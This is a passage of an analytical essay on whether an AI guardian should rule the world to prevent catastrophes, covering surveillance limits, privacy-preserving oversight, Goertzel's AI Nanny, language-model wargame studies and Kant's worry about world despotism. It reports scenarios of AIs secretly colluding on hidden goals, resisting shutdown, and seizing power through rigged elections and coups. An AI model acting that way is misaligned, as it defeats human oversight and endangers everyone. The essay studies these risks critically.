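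Human reviewers can clear most of the innocent people flagged, but they can also clear some plotters by mistake. If officers correctly dismissed 99 per cent of the 8.2 million false alarms, 82,000 would remain, or ten for each plotter. If they also wrongly dismissed 1 per cent of the 8,200 real plotters, 82 would go free, which would bring the number of attacks back to 82.

A similar failure occurred recently at a company, OpenAI. In June 2025 its automated system detected the ChatGPT account of an 18-year-old Canadian. OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that its staff had reviewed and banned the account but had not told the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026, police allege, she killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*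 (2026). eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reported that she had also opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after police named her.

The company later said its revised rules would have sent the case to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). A lower threshold would have helped here, but it would also lead companies to report more people who write about violence and never commit any.

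### What gives an attacker away?

Bostrom says the success of preventive policing depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how much of the preparation an observer could see, and whether the preparation looks different from permitted behaviour.

The longer a plot takes, the more chances the police have to notice it. If a system has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a plot on any given day, it will miss only 2.6 per cent of plots that take a year but 99 per cent of those that take a day. The police also need time to arrive. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study of China for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cites a police newspaper's account of an arrest in Hangzhou. The city's system recognized a fugitive in the street, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Even that response would be too slow if someone could assemble a nuclear bomb in ten minutes.

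Visible signs vary just as much. A camera around the neck might well record a person placing a metal object between two sheets of glass. It would reveal much less about a biologist moving clear liquid between tubes, because the movements are the same whether the work will lead to a vaccine or a weapon. The guardian would also need to read the biologist's files and DNA orders, and have enough expertise to understand them. Checking DNA orders, one of the narrower measures Bostrom already recommends, might reveal more about this danger than the cameras would.

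Unforeseen technologies are even harder to guard against. Whoever builds an AI classifier needs some idea of what it should detect, and the inventor of a black ball might use it before anyone else knew it existed. Once the authorities knew, they would have to hide any detailed list of warning signs even from most of their own staff, because the list could serve as a partial recipe.

Bostrom finds it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could protect itself against "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 vulnerabilities. This is reasonable for attacks that take weeks, leave distinctive traces and destroy no more than a city each, but doubtful for attacks that are quick or inconspicuous, and for any technology where one successful attack would be enough to devastate civilization. The world would most need a guardian in these doubtful cases.

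### What can AI surveillance do now?

Police can already pick out a known face in a crowd with very few false alarms. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports on a trial that ran from June to October 2026. Cameras on or near marked police vehicles compared passing faces with a list of people the police were looking for, and officers checked every alert. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. Police made 122 arrests.

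That is one false alert for every 153,000 faces, and about 97 per cent of the alerts were correct. In the London borough of Croydon, cameras scanned 470,000 faces with one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), from the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch. The station cameras show the base-rate problem in practice, because they raised false alerts at less than half the Australian rate, yet their only alert was wrong.

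Other systems make far more mistakes. Police in Roseville, California, examined 1,427 incidents in which AI-powered cameras had flagged a car as stolen or used in a serious crime. 71 per cent of the alerts were wrong, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026).

Even at the Australian error rate, a guardian that scanned the face of everyone in the world once a day would get about 53,000 false alerts daily. More importantly, these cameras can identify only people the police already want to find, so they cannot flag a first-time attacker whom nobody suspects. The Australian results also omit how many wanted people the cameras missed, and P4 depends more on those misses than on false alarms.

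China has gone further in combining cameras, sensors and databases. Shanghai's Pudong district has run a "City Brain" since 2018 that tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to waste disposal, and by 2021 it had at least 290,000 cameras. Authorities in one of the district's towns ordered a platform from the technology company Baidu to detect crowds and raise an alarm. The network serves both street cleaning and public security, so officials can easily put it to new uses. During the protests against Covid-19 lockdowns in 2022, police traced and visited even people who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers at the scene.

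A prison may be the closest thing to Bostrom's Panopticon. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Yancheng Prison was installing cameras and hidden sensors to follow inmates around the clock, with software that would write a daily report on each one. Monitoring a prison is much simpler than monitoring a city, because the guards control the building and know every inmate.

Ryan and colleagues find that the city networks are still at a fairly early stage in using generative AI, which produces text and images. Several cities have announced that they use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to analyse police data or assess risks. But recognizing a face is easier than combining records from many departments and getting officers to act on them in time. AI also does much of China's online censorship, yet more than a hundred job advertisements show that companies still hire people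 for their cultural and political judgement.

Much of this evidence comes from procurement documents and state media, which reveal more about what officials want than about how well the systems work. It does show that a determined state can find people who have taken part in a public protest. But no one has shown that these systems can recognize someone who is secretly preparing a new kind of weapon, which is a different task.

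### Could surveillance protect privacy?

A police officer who opens a bag to check for a bomb can also see everything else inside. Garfinkel (2018) points out that using a trained dog avoids this problem. If the dog were perfectly accurate, the officer would learn only whether the bag contained a bomb. The owner could also see that the officer had used a dog and hear whether it barked. Garfinkel thinks software could do something similar with data.

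Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call the general aim "structured transparency". A system has it to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. They describe three obstacles:

- **The copy problem.** People who receive information can usually do what they like with it.
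- **The bundling problem.** It is hard to reveal one fact without others. A driver who shows a licence to prove her age also shows her address.
- **The recursive oversight problem.** An overseer who prevents misuse becomes another well-informed party who could misuse the information.

Cryptography can reduce the first two. Suppose someone robs three banks, and the police want to know whose phone was near all three. They could collect tens of thousands of phone records and search them. With a technique called secure multiparty computation, they could instead learn only the names that appear in all three sets. Garfinkel cites a 2014 paper that shows how to do this. He believes the Estonian government has used a related method to find tax fraud without collecting companies' private accounts. Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, could let an agency prove that it was following an approved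 procedure without publishing the details.

*Security without Dystopia* combines such tools in a proposed system for detecting planned bombings, hijackings or bioterrorism. AI would search detailed data inside a sealed system and report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could then ask a limited number of questions about that case, and would need substantial evidence to see more. Several independent parties would have to consent to the most sensitive steps. Encryption can enforce this by dividing a key among them so that none can use it alone.

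Parts of this already exist. Census offices limit the questions researchers can ask of their data, and banks look for fraud in anonymized transactions. The Australian police cameras automatically blurred the faces of people who were not on the list and deleted their data. But *Security without Dystopia* calls its design for domestic threats a "sketch", and warns that larger systems would be more complex, have more points of attack and be harder to trust. In 2020 Trask and colleagues noted that some of the cryptographic methods needed heavy computation even for simple tasks, and that the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use.

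Better software would not remove the conflict between preventing abuse and catching every attacker. Suppose three officials must all approve before anyone can identify a suspect. If each would independently approve 5 per cent of improper requests, all three would approve only one in 8,000. But if each would also independently refuse 5 per cent of justified requests, at least one would block 14 per cent of justified requests. Requiring only two of the three approvals would make both error rates about 0.7 per cent, which is still thousands of times higher than one in 800,000. Waiting for approvals also takes time the police might not have.

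Encryption also cannot determine what should count as a threat. Trask and colleagues deliberately address only how to enforce flows of information, not which flows are desirable. The same sealed system could search for dissidents as discreetly as for bomb-makers if its controllers changed the rules. National institutions could perhaps check one another's changes, but a world authority would have no equal to check it, so it would face the recursive oversight problem in its most severe form.

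Besides limiting abuse, Nielsen's "provably beneficial surveillance" would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. It would have to protect many kinds of privacy and leave people free to develop most science and technology. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere, since nobody can prove mathematically how a real police force will behave.

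Nielsen is encouraged that Apple, Google and even the US National Security Agency seem to have done much less harm than he would have expected, given how much they know about people. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Apple cannot arrest its customers, and they can buy another phone. His more persuasive reason for hope is that nobody has properly tried some obvious improvements. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, and their designers have rarely divided the work among people with different motives. Nielsen leaves the design to future work, and he suspects there are better answers to the vulnerable world hypothesis than universal surveillance.

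### Watching citizens does not restrain states

Even a perfect system of this kind would not remove the Type-2a danger if each government ran its own. A government that put a tag on every missile officer would learn only that its orders were being carried out.

Domestic surveillance could also make rival governments more afraid of each other. Szilard's 1945 plan relied on informants inside each country to reveal secret weapons work. A government that monitored everyone continuously could catch most informants before they told anyone, so its rivals would have less reason to believe its promises. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a centralized AI police force might free rulers from the fear of revolt. If robots had also replaced human workers, a ruler might be able to kill much of the population without losing power or wrecking the economy. He counts mass killing by several such regimes as a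 special case of a Type-2a vulnerability if the combined death toll reaches the threshold for devastation.

Some of the same techniques might help states trust one another. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other fly surveillance aircraft with restricted sensors over military sites, inspect missile facilities on agreed terms and photograph open silos from space. *Security without Dystopia* treats these as early forms of structured transparency. Researchers have since borrowed ideas from cryptography to check nuclear warheads without exposing their designs. Methods like these could ease the dilemma over inspection that helped defeat the plans of 1946. But they work only on what a government agrees to show, so they cannot find a hidden plant.

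Bostrom acknowledges that better surveillance could make arms treaties easier to verify. But he thinks it is equally plausible that stronger domestic policing would, on balance, increase the danger of war unless there were also a reliable way to settle disputes between states.

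## Why would the guardian be an AI?

P5, the premise that AI would have to run the world authority, goes beyond Bostrom's surveillance scheme, which leaves decisions to human officers. A defender of P5 has to show that human institutions would fail as guardians even with the best AI tools, and that an AI in charge would succeed.

### Torres's supersingleton

Torres argues for an AI guardian by elimination. Some scholars have proposed that states respond to the spread of destructive power by becoming a little "less liberal" and monitoring their citizens on a large scale. Torres objects that the same spread weakens law enforcement, so states would lose strength just when they needed it. Torres concludes that the only remaining option is the "supersingleton", which would be ruled by a friendly superintelligence under a "post-singularity social contract". A friendly superintelligence is an AI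 that is far more capable than people and reliably promotes their well-being.

The step about states is doubtful because it seems to compare future attackers with present-day police. By the time anyone could build a friendly superintelligence, governments would have very powerful AI, and Bostrom expects surveillance technology to increase their control over their populations. Torres's argument requires that attackers gain more from new technology than police forces do, even when the police have AI nearly as good as the supersingleton's. If attackers did gain more, the supersingleton's remaining advantage might be mainly that it covered every country, which is a reason to have a single authority whether or not an AI runs it.

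Torres concludes that the argument gives researchers a new reason to prioritize the "control problem", which is how to make sure that a superhuman AI benefits people. One can accept this without wanting anyone to build a supersingleton.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel proposes a less powerful machine that he thinks engineers could build sooner. He calls it an AI Nanny because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He wants it to delay the "Singularity", runaway growth in machine intelligence, until people know how to make that growth turn out well. His argument has five premises.

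1. Nobody can practicably stop technology from advancing at an accelerating rate.
2. As it advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor new technology worldwide and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would probably bring about a good Singularity.
5. Permanent or very long restrictions on new technology are undesirable.

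Goertzel regards the fifth premise as a value judgement and the others as likely but uncertain claims of fact. The third premise should establish P5, but it is only the claim that people will be unable to keep watch. This leaves open whether they could if AI did the watching and reported to them.

The nanny would be "somewhat" more intelligent than people, which for Goertzel means perhaps as much as people are more intelligent than apes. That is a large gap, since apes have no say in what people do with their forests. The nanny would control a huge force of robots and be connected to surveillance systems worldwide, robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. It would choose the actions it calculated would best serve a fixed set of goals.

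Some of those goals would restrain the nanny, giving it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its instructions. Other goals go far beyond preventing catastrophe, such as helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would also have to prevent technologies that threatened its ability to pursue its other goals, and give up control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

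The idea does not require a time limit. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), a follow-up in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, considers a nanny that might delay the Singularity or prevent it forever. Preventing it forever conflicts with Goertzel's own fifth premise if that means restricting technology indefinitely.

### Would a nanny be easier to make safe?

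Goertzel responded in 2011 to the objection that a nanny is too hard to build, saying that it might take a couple of decades of determined effort and pointing to the Manhattan Project. He divides the problem into building a slightly superhuman AI and turning it into a nanny. He expects the second part to be fairly easy if the AI has explicit goals written by its designers, as in the kind of system he was working on. He concedes that it could be harder if the AI copies the human brain and its designers do not understand it well. Today's leading AI models are closer to the harder case, because developers shape their behaviour through training and the models contain no list of goals that an engineer could read or edit.

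Goertzel also denies that power would corrupt the AI nanny. He thinks "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to become greedy. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power whatever their goals were. Goertzel answers that this applies to an AI competing with rivals of similar strength, and the nanny would have no such rivals.

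This answer overlooks a motive for conflict that doesn't require equal rivals. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015), a survey of proposals for managing advanced AI, summarizes Omohundro's point without mentioning such rivals. Extra resources and continued existence help with nearly any goal, so an AI could have a reason to resist people who might switch it off, even if they were much weaker. Goertzel's restraints are meant to prevent this, so the safety of his proposal depends heavily on whether they work.

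He admits that specifying the goals precisely is "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". The nanny might even misinterpret the instruction to consider that it might be misinterpreting its instructions. He recommends getting a sense of how it behaves before giving it too much power. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the nanny had taken control.

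The AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed the fourth premise. According to LessWrong, a website about AI and reasoning, they argued that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, building a nanny would save little time, because anyone who could build a safe one would be close to being able to build a friendly superintelligence.

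Goertzel has a partial defence. His nanny does not redesign itself, so its builders need not ensure that its goals survive thousands of rounds of self-improvement, which he considers a very difficult problem. But to avoid doing what a strong majority would oppose, the nanny would still have to predict how billions of people would judge plans they had never heard of. A machine built only to stop mass murder would need less of this knowledge, though it would still have to know which ways of stopping a murderer people would find acceptable. The objection is therefore serious for Goertzel's nanny and somewhat less serious for a guardian with a narrower task.

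### What would people be unable to do?

Supporters of an AI guardian can claim that it would be faster than human officials, cover more people, apply rules more consistently, have no personal ambition and enforce treaties more credibly. Several of these benefits don't require putting an AI in charge.

Watching the whole world requires AI, because people could never look at all the recordings. Deciding what to do about the suspicious cases is a much smaller task. If a system wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of humanity each year, or 8.2 million people, about 36,000 officers working 1,800 hours a year could spend eight hours on each case. If it wrongly flagged that many people every day, the same care would take over 13 million officers. So whether people can keep the final decision depends mainly on how accurate the AI's screening is.

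An AI's speed matters only where harm would occur before a person could respond. If someone were assembling a bomb, the slow part would be getting police or a drone there, and an AI in charge would face the same delay. A cyberattack or a missile might leave too little time for human approval, but people could still decide in advance which automatic responses to allow.

Faster decisions also leave less time to catch mistakes. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the 2010 "flash crash", when rapid automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. Keeping a person involved in the decision does not remove the danger. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current AI could speed up a crisis, amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information.

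Lack of ambition is different, because an AI that only assists a human ruler cannot pass it on. A dictator with a perfectly selfless AI adviser could still pursue personal ambitions. Only an AI that made the decisions itself, and that no person or group secretly controlled, could remove human ambition from the top of the system.

The best case for P5 is enforcement against powerful states. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep some nuclear weapons to deter any country that tried to rearm. If a council of national representatives controlled those weapons, every government would wonder whether the council would act against a great power. Baruch's plan in 1946 had the same weakness. A threat from an AI with its own forces and a fixed rule might be more credible. Survey experiments offer a little evidence for this. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) cites them as showing that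 nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems reduce human control. But reducing human control would also make it hard to call off a mistaken attack.

### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, imagines a treaty of this kind. In one of its two endings, the United States and China are in an arms race and each relies on a superintelligent AI. The two AIs negotiate a peace treaty whose central provision is that both countries will replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will enforce the terms.

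Both countries start making chips that can run only Consensus-1 and that reveal any tampering. Each country has its own copy of the AI, and the chips will visibly destroy themselves if anyone changes it to favour one side. The governments then gradually hand over their decisions to Consensus-1.

This would solve a problem that the negotiators of 1946 could not. Neither country would have to trust the other's officials, and checking the chips need not reveal where either country's military bases are. Each government could confirm that the machine enforcing the treaty on its rival was the one both had accepted.

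In the story, however, the two AIs that design Consensus-1 are secretly pursuing their own goals. They make a private bargain and build those goals into Consensus-1, which later kills almost everyone with biological weapons. A story is not evidence of how likely this is, but it shows the limit of the safeguard. Checks on chips can prove that nobody has altered a program since the two governments approved it, but not that the program will do what the governments wanted. The governments in the story relied on the AIs to tell them whether it would.

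A weaker arrangement would use AI only to detect violations. It could analyse satellite images, sensor readings and factory records, and report to both governments, which would decide how to respond. A hidden flaw in the system would do less harm because the system would control no weapons. But either government could ignore its reports, so the problem that an AI enforcer is supposed to solve would remain.

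Timing is another difficulty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that some of the challenges of very rapid progress will come before anyone has a superintelligence that shares human aims. A guardian that depends on such a superintelligence could not help with those challenges.

### Are AI models more peaceable than people?

P5 may rest partly on AI having better judgement or more restraint than human leaders. Existing models offer a limited test of this. Researchers have put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries during a crisis.

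*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, reports an early experiment of this kind. As *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, eight AI "nations" dealt with each other over 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to attack. The games began from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

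In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between models and people, testing models and national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They concluded that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes to the scenario affected those responses considerably.

Payne's 2026 study tested newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose its actual move. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing a choice with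 a more violent one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents worsened attacks or threats that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear step, its opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

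Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. A developer that tested it only without deadlines would have thought it far more restrained than it was.

Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. This often helped it win, but states could not safely plan around a guardian that behaved this way.

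The rules of Payne's game explain some of the violence. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a big enough lead won the game. A player that cared only about winning therefore had a reason to escalate. No people played the same game, so the 95 per cent figure can't be compared with a human one. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

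In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a different result when they changed the rules. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, described their own moves instead of picking from a menu, and at first set their own aims. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again when one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when League and Dawson told that country's player to settle the dispute on the country's own terms.

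League and Dawson suggest that the aims a game sets may matter more than any warlike tendency in the models, but they ran each version only a few times and cannot tell which difference from Payne's design was responsible. Their explanation would be only partly reassuring about an AI guardian, because a guardian must have an objective, and "prevent the devastation of civilization" could seem to justify almost any amount of force.

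The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked single questions instead of running games. It gave eight models from American and Chinese developers 151 expert-written scenarios, in many versions, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. Every model chose to use them less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The contrast with Payne's results suggests that the format strongly affects what models choose, though the two studies also used mostly different models.

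The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, with the options in random order, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, but 10 per cent when advising the United States in otherwise identical situations. Some of that gap may reflect the countries' real policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

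These results count against the claim that an AI guardian would automatically apply a rule in the same way to everyone. They do not settle whether AI is more dangerous than human leaders. It would be unfair to compare simulated nuclear strikes with the human record of no real ones since 1945, because people also take risks in games that they might avoid in reality. League and Dawson note that wargames give players a strong bias towards action. The models were also playing national leaders with something to win, which is a different role from an impartial guardian's. Developers have since released stronger models.

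Peaceful results would not prove that a model was safe, either. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames can expose a model's failures but cannot show that it is fit for real decisions. In an open-ended game, a language model may both choose a country's action and decide what happens as a result, so the outcome can seem to confirm the model's mistaken ideas about war.

### How could an AI guardian gain power?

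Goertzel sees two ways to install an AI nanny. Powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they do now, or one party could build it and put it in charge without asking anyone else. He was hopeful about cooperation in 2011 because he thought the world was moving towards greater unity. Since then, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons has expired.

Agreement would also require most nuclear powers to reverse their position on AI and nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form that people, not machines, will decide whether to launch a nuclear attack. These governments might accept AI inspectors without breaking that promise, but probably not an AI with a nuclear arsenal. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*,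 doubt that states would create even a world agency with the power to destroy dangerous AI laboratories unless a spectacular accident came first.

Gradual reliance would not need a treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how AI systems might begin as obedient tools and make more and more of the decisions, until replacing them became very difficult. Human officers could keep their formal authority while approving almost everything the AI recommended. Nobody would have to decide to create a guardian, so people might never check whether its goals were suitable. But this process alone would not produce a single guardian, because governments and companies would come to depend on different systems, which might serve rival interests.

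Turchin and colleagues discuss ways one AI might pull ahead peacefully. It could succeed in business, or be so good at finding settlements that every government wanted it as a negotiator. They also cite a scenario by the physicist Max Tegmark in which an AI starts by making money and ends up rigging elections and staging coups.

The third route is for one state or company to impose the guardian. Bostrom remarks that a sufficiently dominant superpower could in theory provide the necessary global governance. This is sometimes a reason to take the route seriously, but it also weakens P5, because the superpower's government could be entirely human even if AI had made the country dominant.

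A company would start further from controlling the world than a superpower, since it has no army and depends on a state's laws, electricity and protection. It would need either a government's help or an AI capable enough to overcome governments. Turchin and colleagues think the main problem with any plan to take over the world with the first advanced AI is that it creates a motive to turn AI into a weapon. In one version they list, a nuclear power uses narrower AI to improve its ability to strike first, which could create the danger of a "safe first strike".

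## Would a world authority become a despotism, as Kant feared?

An AI guardian would have final authority everywhere on Earth, however it came to power. Einstein was willing to risk a world tyranny to avoid another war. Many philosophers have judged tyranny to be the greater danger, and if they are right, P6 is in serious doubt. They often rely on a few lines from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795).

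### Kant's argument

Like supporters of a guardian, Kant starts from the premise that states with no common law above them are in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, because each constantly threatens its neighbours. He thinks individuals in that position ought to submit to a common government, and that reason requires states to do the same. They should accept public laws that bind them all and form a "state of peoples", which would grow until it covered the Earth. But states "do not want this at all", so Kant proposes instead a voluntary league that would try to prevent wars without governing its members. He admits that war could still break out at any time.

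Later in the essay, Kant argues that separate states, even in a condition of war, are better than one power that outgrows the others and absorbs them. His reason is that "as the range of government expands laws progressively lose their vigor". A "soulless despotism" then destroys "the seed of good" and finally decays into anarchy. Despotism may bring peace for a time by draining everyone's energy, but Kant calls it the graveyard of freedom. He thought every ruler would like to secure peace by ruling the world, but that differences of language and religion stood in the way.

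Kant called a government despotic if the same ruler makes the laws and carries them out, treating the public will as a private will. A republican government gives these two powers to separate bodies. A king can therefore govern in a republican way, and a democracy without this separation is despotic.

Kant thought a well-meaning ruler could still be a despot. In a 1793 essay, he wrote that a government that treats its subjects like children who cannot tell what is good for them is "the greatest despotism thinkable". Goertzel named his AI Nanny after this relationship, although he wanted the arrangement to end within 200 years. Even a machine without greed or ambition would be a despot in Kant's sense if it both made and enforced its own rules.

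### Is the danger in the conquest or in the size?

Kleingeld (2004), in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, argues that Kant objected to unification by force and never gave up the ideal of a world federation. Even a bad state is an improvement for people without any government, because they have no legal order to lose, but states already have laws. If states had a right to force one another into a union, the strongest would set the terms and might destroy freedoms that the citizens of a weaker republic already have. Force would be wrong even against a tyranny, because people may want to be rid of their ruler without wanting to join the union that removes him. On this reading, Kant's league of states is a first step, and states should federate once their citizens are willing, which Kant once expected to take "thousands of years".

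According to Fang's *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein reads the line about soulless despotism as a rejection of colonialism. Fang disagrees with both readings and argues that Kant saw the danger in any world state, even a republic that states founded voluntarily. A violent origin does not determine how a state governs later, and Kant accepted that most states began in violence. In the 1793 essay, he also worried that a common constitution for the world might lead to "the most fearful despotism", as had happened with "states that have grown too large".

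Fang's reading better fits Kant's explanation of the despotism. As Kleingeld stresses, Kant is describing a union in which one power absorbs the others, but he blames the despotism on the extent of the government, not on the force that created it. Kleingeld's reading makes better sense of Kant's repeated claim that reason demands a state of peoples, which would be an odd demand if such a state were likely to end in tyranny.

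The disagreement matters for a guardian that states create by consent. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant would have no objection in principle if every people agreed. Consent among the nuclear powers alone would not be enough. Kleingeld criticizes a 1988 proposal by the philosopher Thomas Carson in which the great powers would agree on a world government and then compel all other countries to join. On Ripstein's reading, Kant's objection would not apply to a guardian that every country had freely accepted either. If Fang is right, though, consent at the founding offers no protection against the guardian later becoming a despotism.

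Kleingeld's federation would also have to wait until every people is ready, so it could form long after the first black ball.

### What would AI change?

Kant's first step, that laws weaken as a government's territory grows, was reasonable in 1795. Orders travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, and a distant governor could ignore them for months. Fang accepts that technology can largely solve this problem. AI could go further, because the same software could monitor every district and direct its police without relying on local officials, who might take bribes or sympathize with their neighbours.

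If enforcement at a distance became that easy, laws would not have to weaken as a state's territory grew, and the state might never decay into anarchy. The despotism would remain, and it would be more stable than the one Kant imagined, because the weakening of laws was the only thing in his prediction that would have ended it. This is an inference from Kant's argument that neither he nor Fang makes.

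AI could also block a path to reform. Kant thought that monarchies could improve gradually because a single ruler cannot govern alone. As Fang explains, a monarch has to appoint officials and give them general rules. Even if the rules begin as one person's whims, they become public and predictable, and later reformers can build on them. A ruler with capable AI might need few officials and so have less reason to publish rules. This too is an inference, and it applies to national dictators as much as to a world government.

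On Fang's account, Kant's main protection against abuse of power was a public that argues about politics and openly opposes unjust laws. Fang doubts that such a public could exist in a world state, because the state's decisions would be so general, and so far from most people's lives, that few would see how their own interests were at stake. In support, Fang cites a 2020 review of research that found less political participation in larger communities.

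That review was about municipalities, so it provides little evidence about moving from a country to the whole world. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, and about two-thirds of its electorate voted in the 2024 general election. AI translation could also help people debate across languages. Fang would reply that people need a motive to take part as well as the means, and that governments have more motive and resources than citizens to exploit new technology.

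A guardian like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would not be remote, since everyone would wear a part of it. Secrecy would hinder public debate more than remoteness would. Kant held that every claim of right must be capable of being made public, because a ruler who announced an unjust law would provoke general resistance. The guardian could announce that nobody may build a certain weapon. But if it had to keep secret the warning signs it looked for, the public could not judge whether its accusations were fair.

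A world despotism would have no foreign rivals, so it would escape two pressures that Kant thought despotic states faced. He believed that only the danger of war still moderated despotism in his time, because rulers needed wealth to be strong and their subjects could not produce it without some freedom. Kleingeld adds that Kant expected despotic states to exhaust themselves through war and so give reformers a chance, as he thought had happened in France.

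However, AI might weaken the first of these pressures in separate states too. If machines did most of the work, a government could become rich and powerful without keeping its citizens free. Rivalry between states would then do less to protect freedom, so a world state would lose less by having no rivals than Fang supposes.

### Tyranny or civil war?

Twentieth-century critics turned Kant's sequence into two separate objections. *The Universal Republic* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2024) quotes the best-known versions. The political theorist Hannah Arendt called world government "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny", and Kenneth Waltz wrote that its prospect "would be an invitation to prepare for world civil war".

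According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Waltz expected a world government, even one without an evil ruler, to behave as national governments do and pursue its own interests at the expense of the states beneath it. Those states would then have reason to resist it or try to control it, and they could start preparing at the mere prospect of such a government. With an AI guardian, they would be competing for the power to decide its goals. A country that expected to be excluded from that decision would have a reason to act early, perhaps by attacking the project.

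The American philosopher John Rawls combined the two objections in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He said he was following Kant in thinking that a world government would be either a global despotism or "a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife", as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom. Kleingeld replies that Rawls cannot settle the question by appealing to Kant, because Kant's reasons applied to an empire under one dominant state, not to a federation.

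Rawls's two outcomes require different amounts of central power. A weak world authority could fail to prevent civil war, but it would struggle to impose a lasting tyranny. An AI guardian strong enough to stop every rebellion would avoid the fragile empire, but it would also have all the force a despotism needs. An authority that can reliably catch one person with a pathogen could probably also catch the organizers of an uprising. P4 therefore weakens the civil-war objection but strengthens the tyranny objection.

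Both objections are predictions about how politics works, and Koenig-Archibugi complains that writers on world government have seldom tested such predictions. He notes that some leading theorists, including Rawls, dismissed world government just by citing what Kant had written two centuries earlier.

### Could a world state stay democratic?

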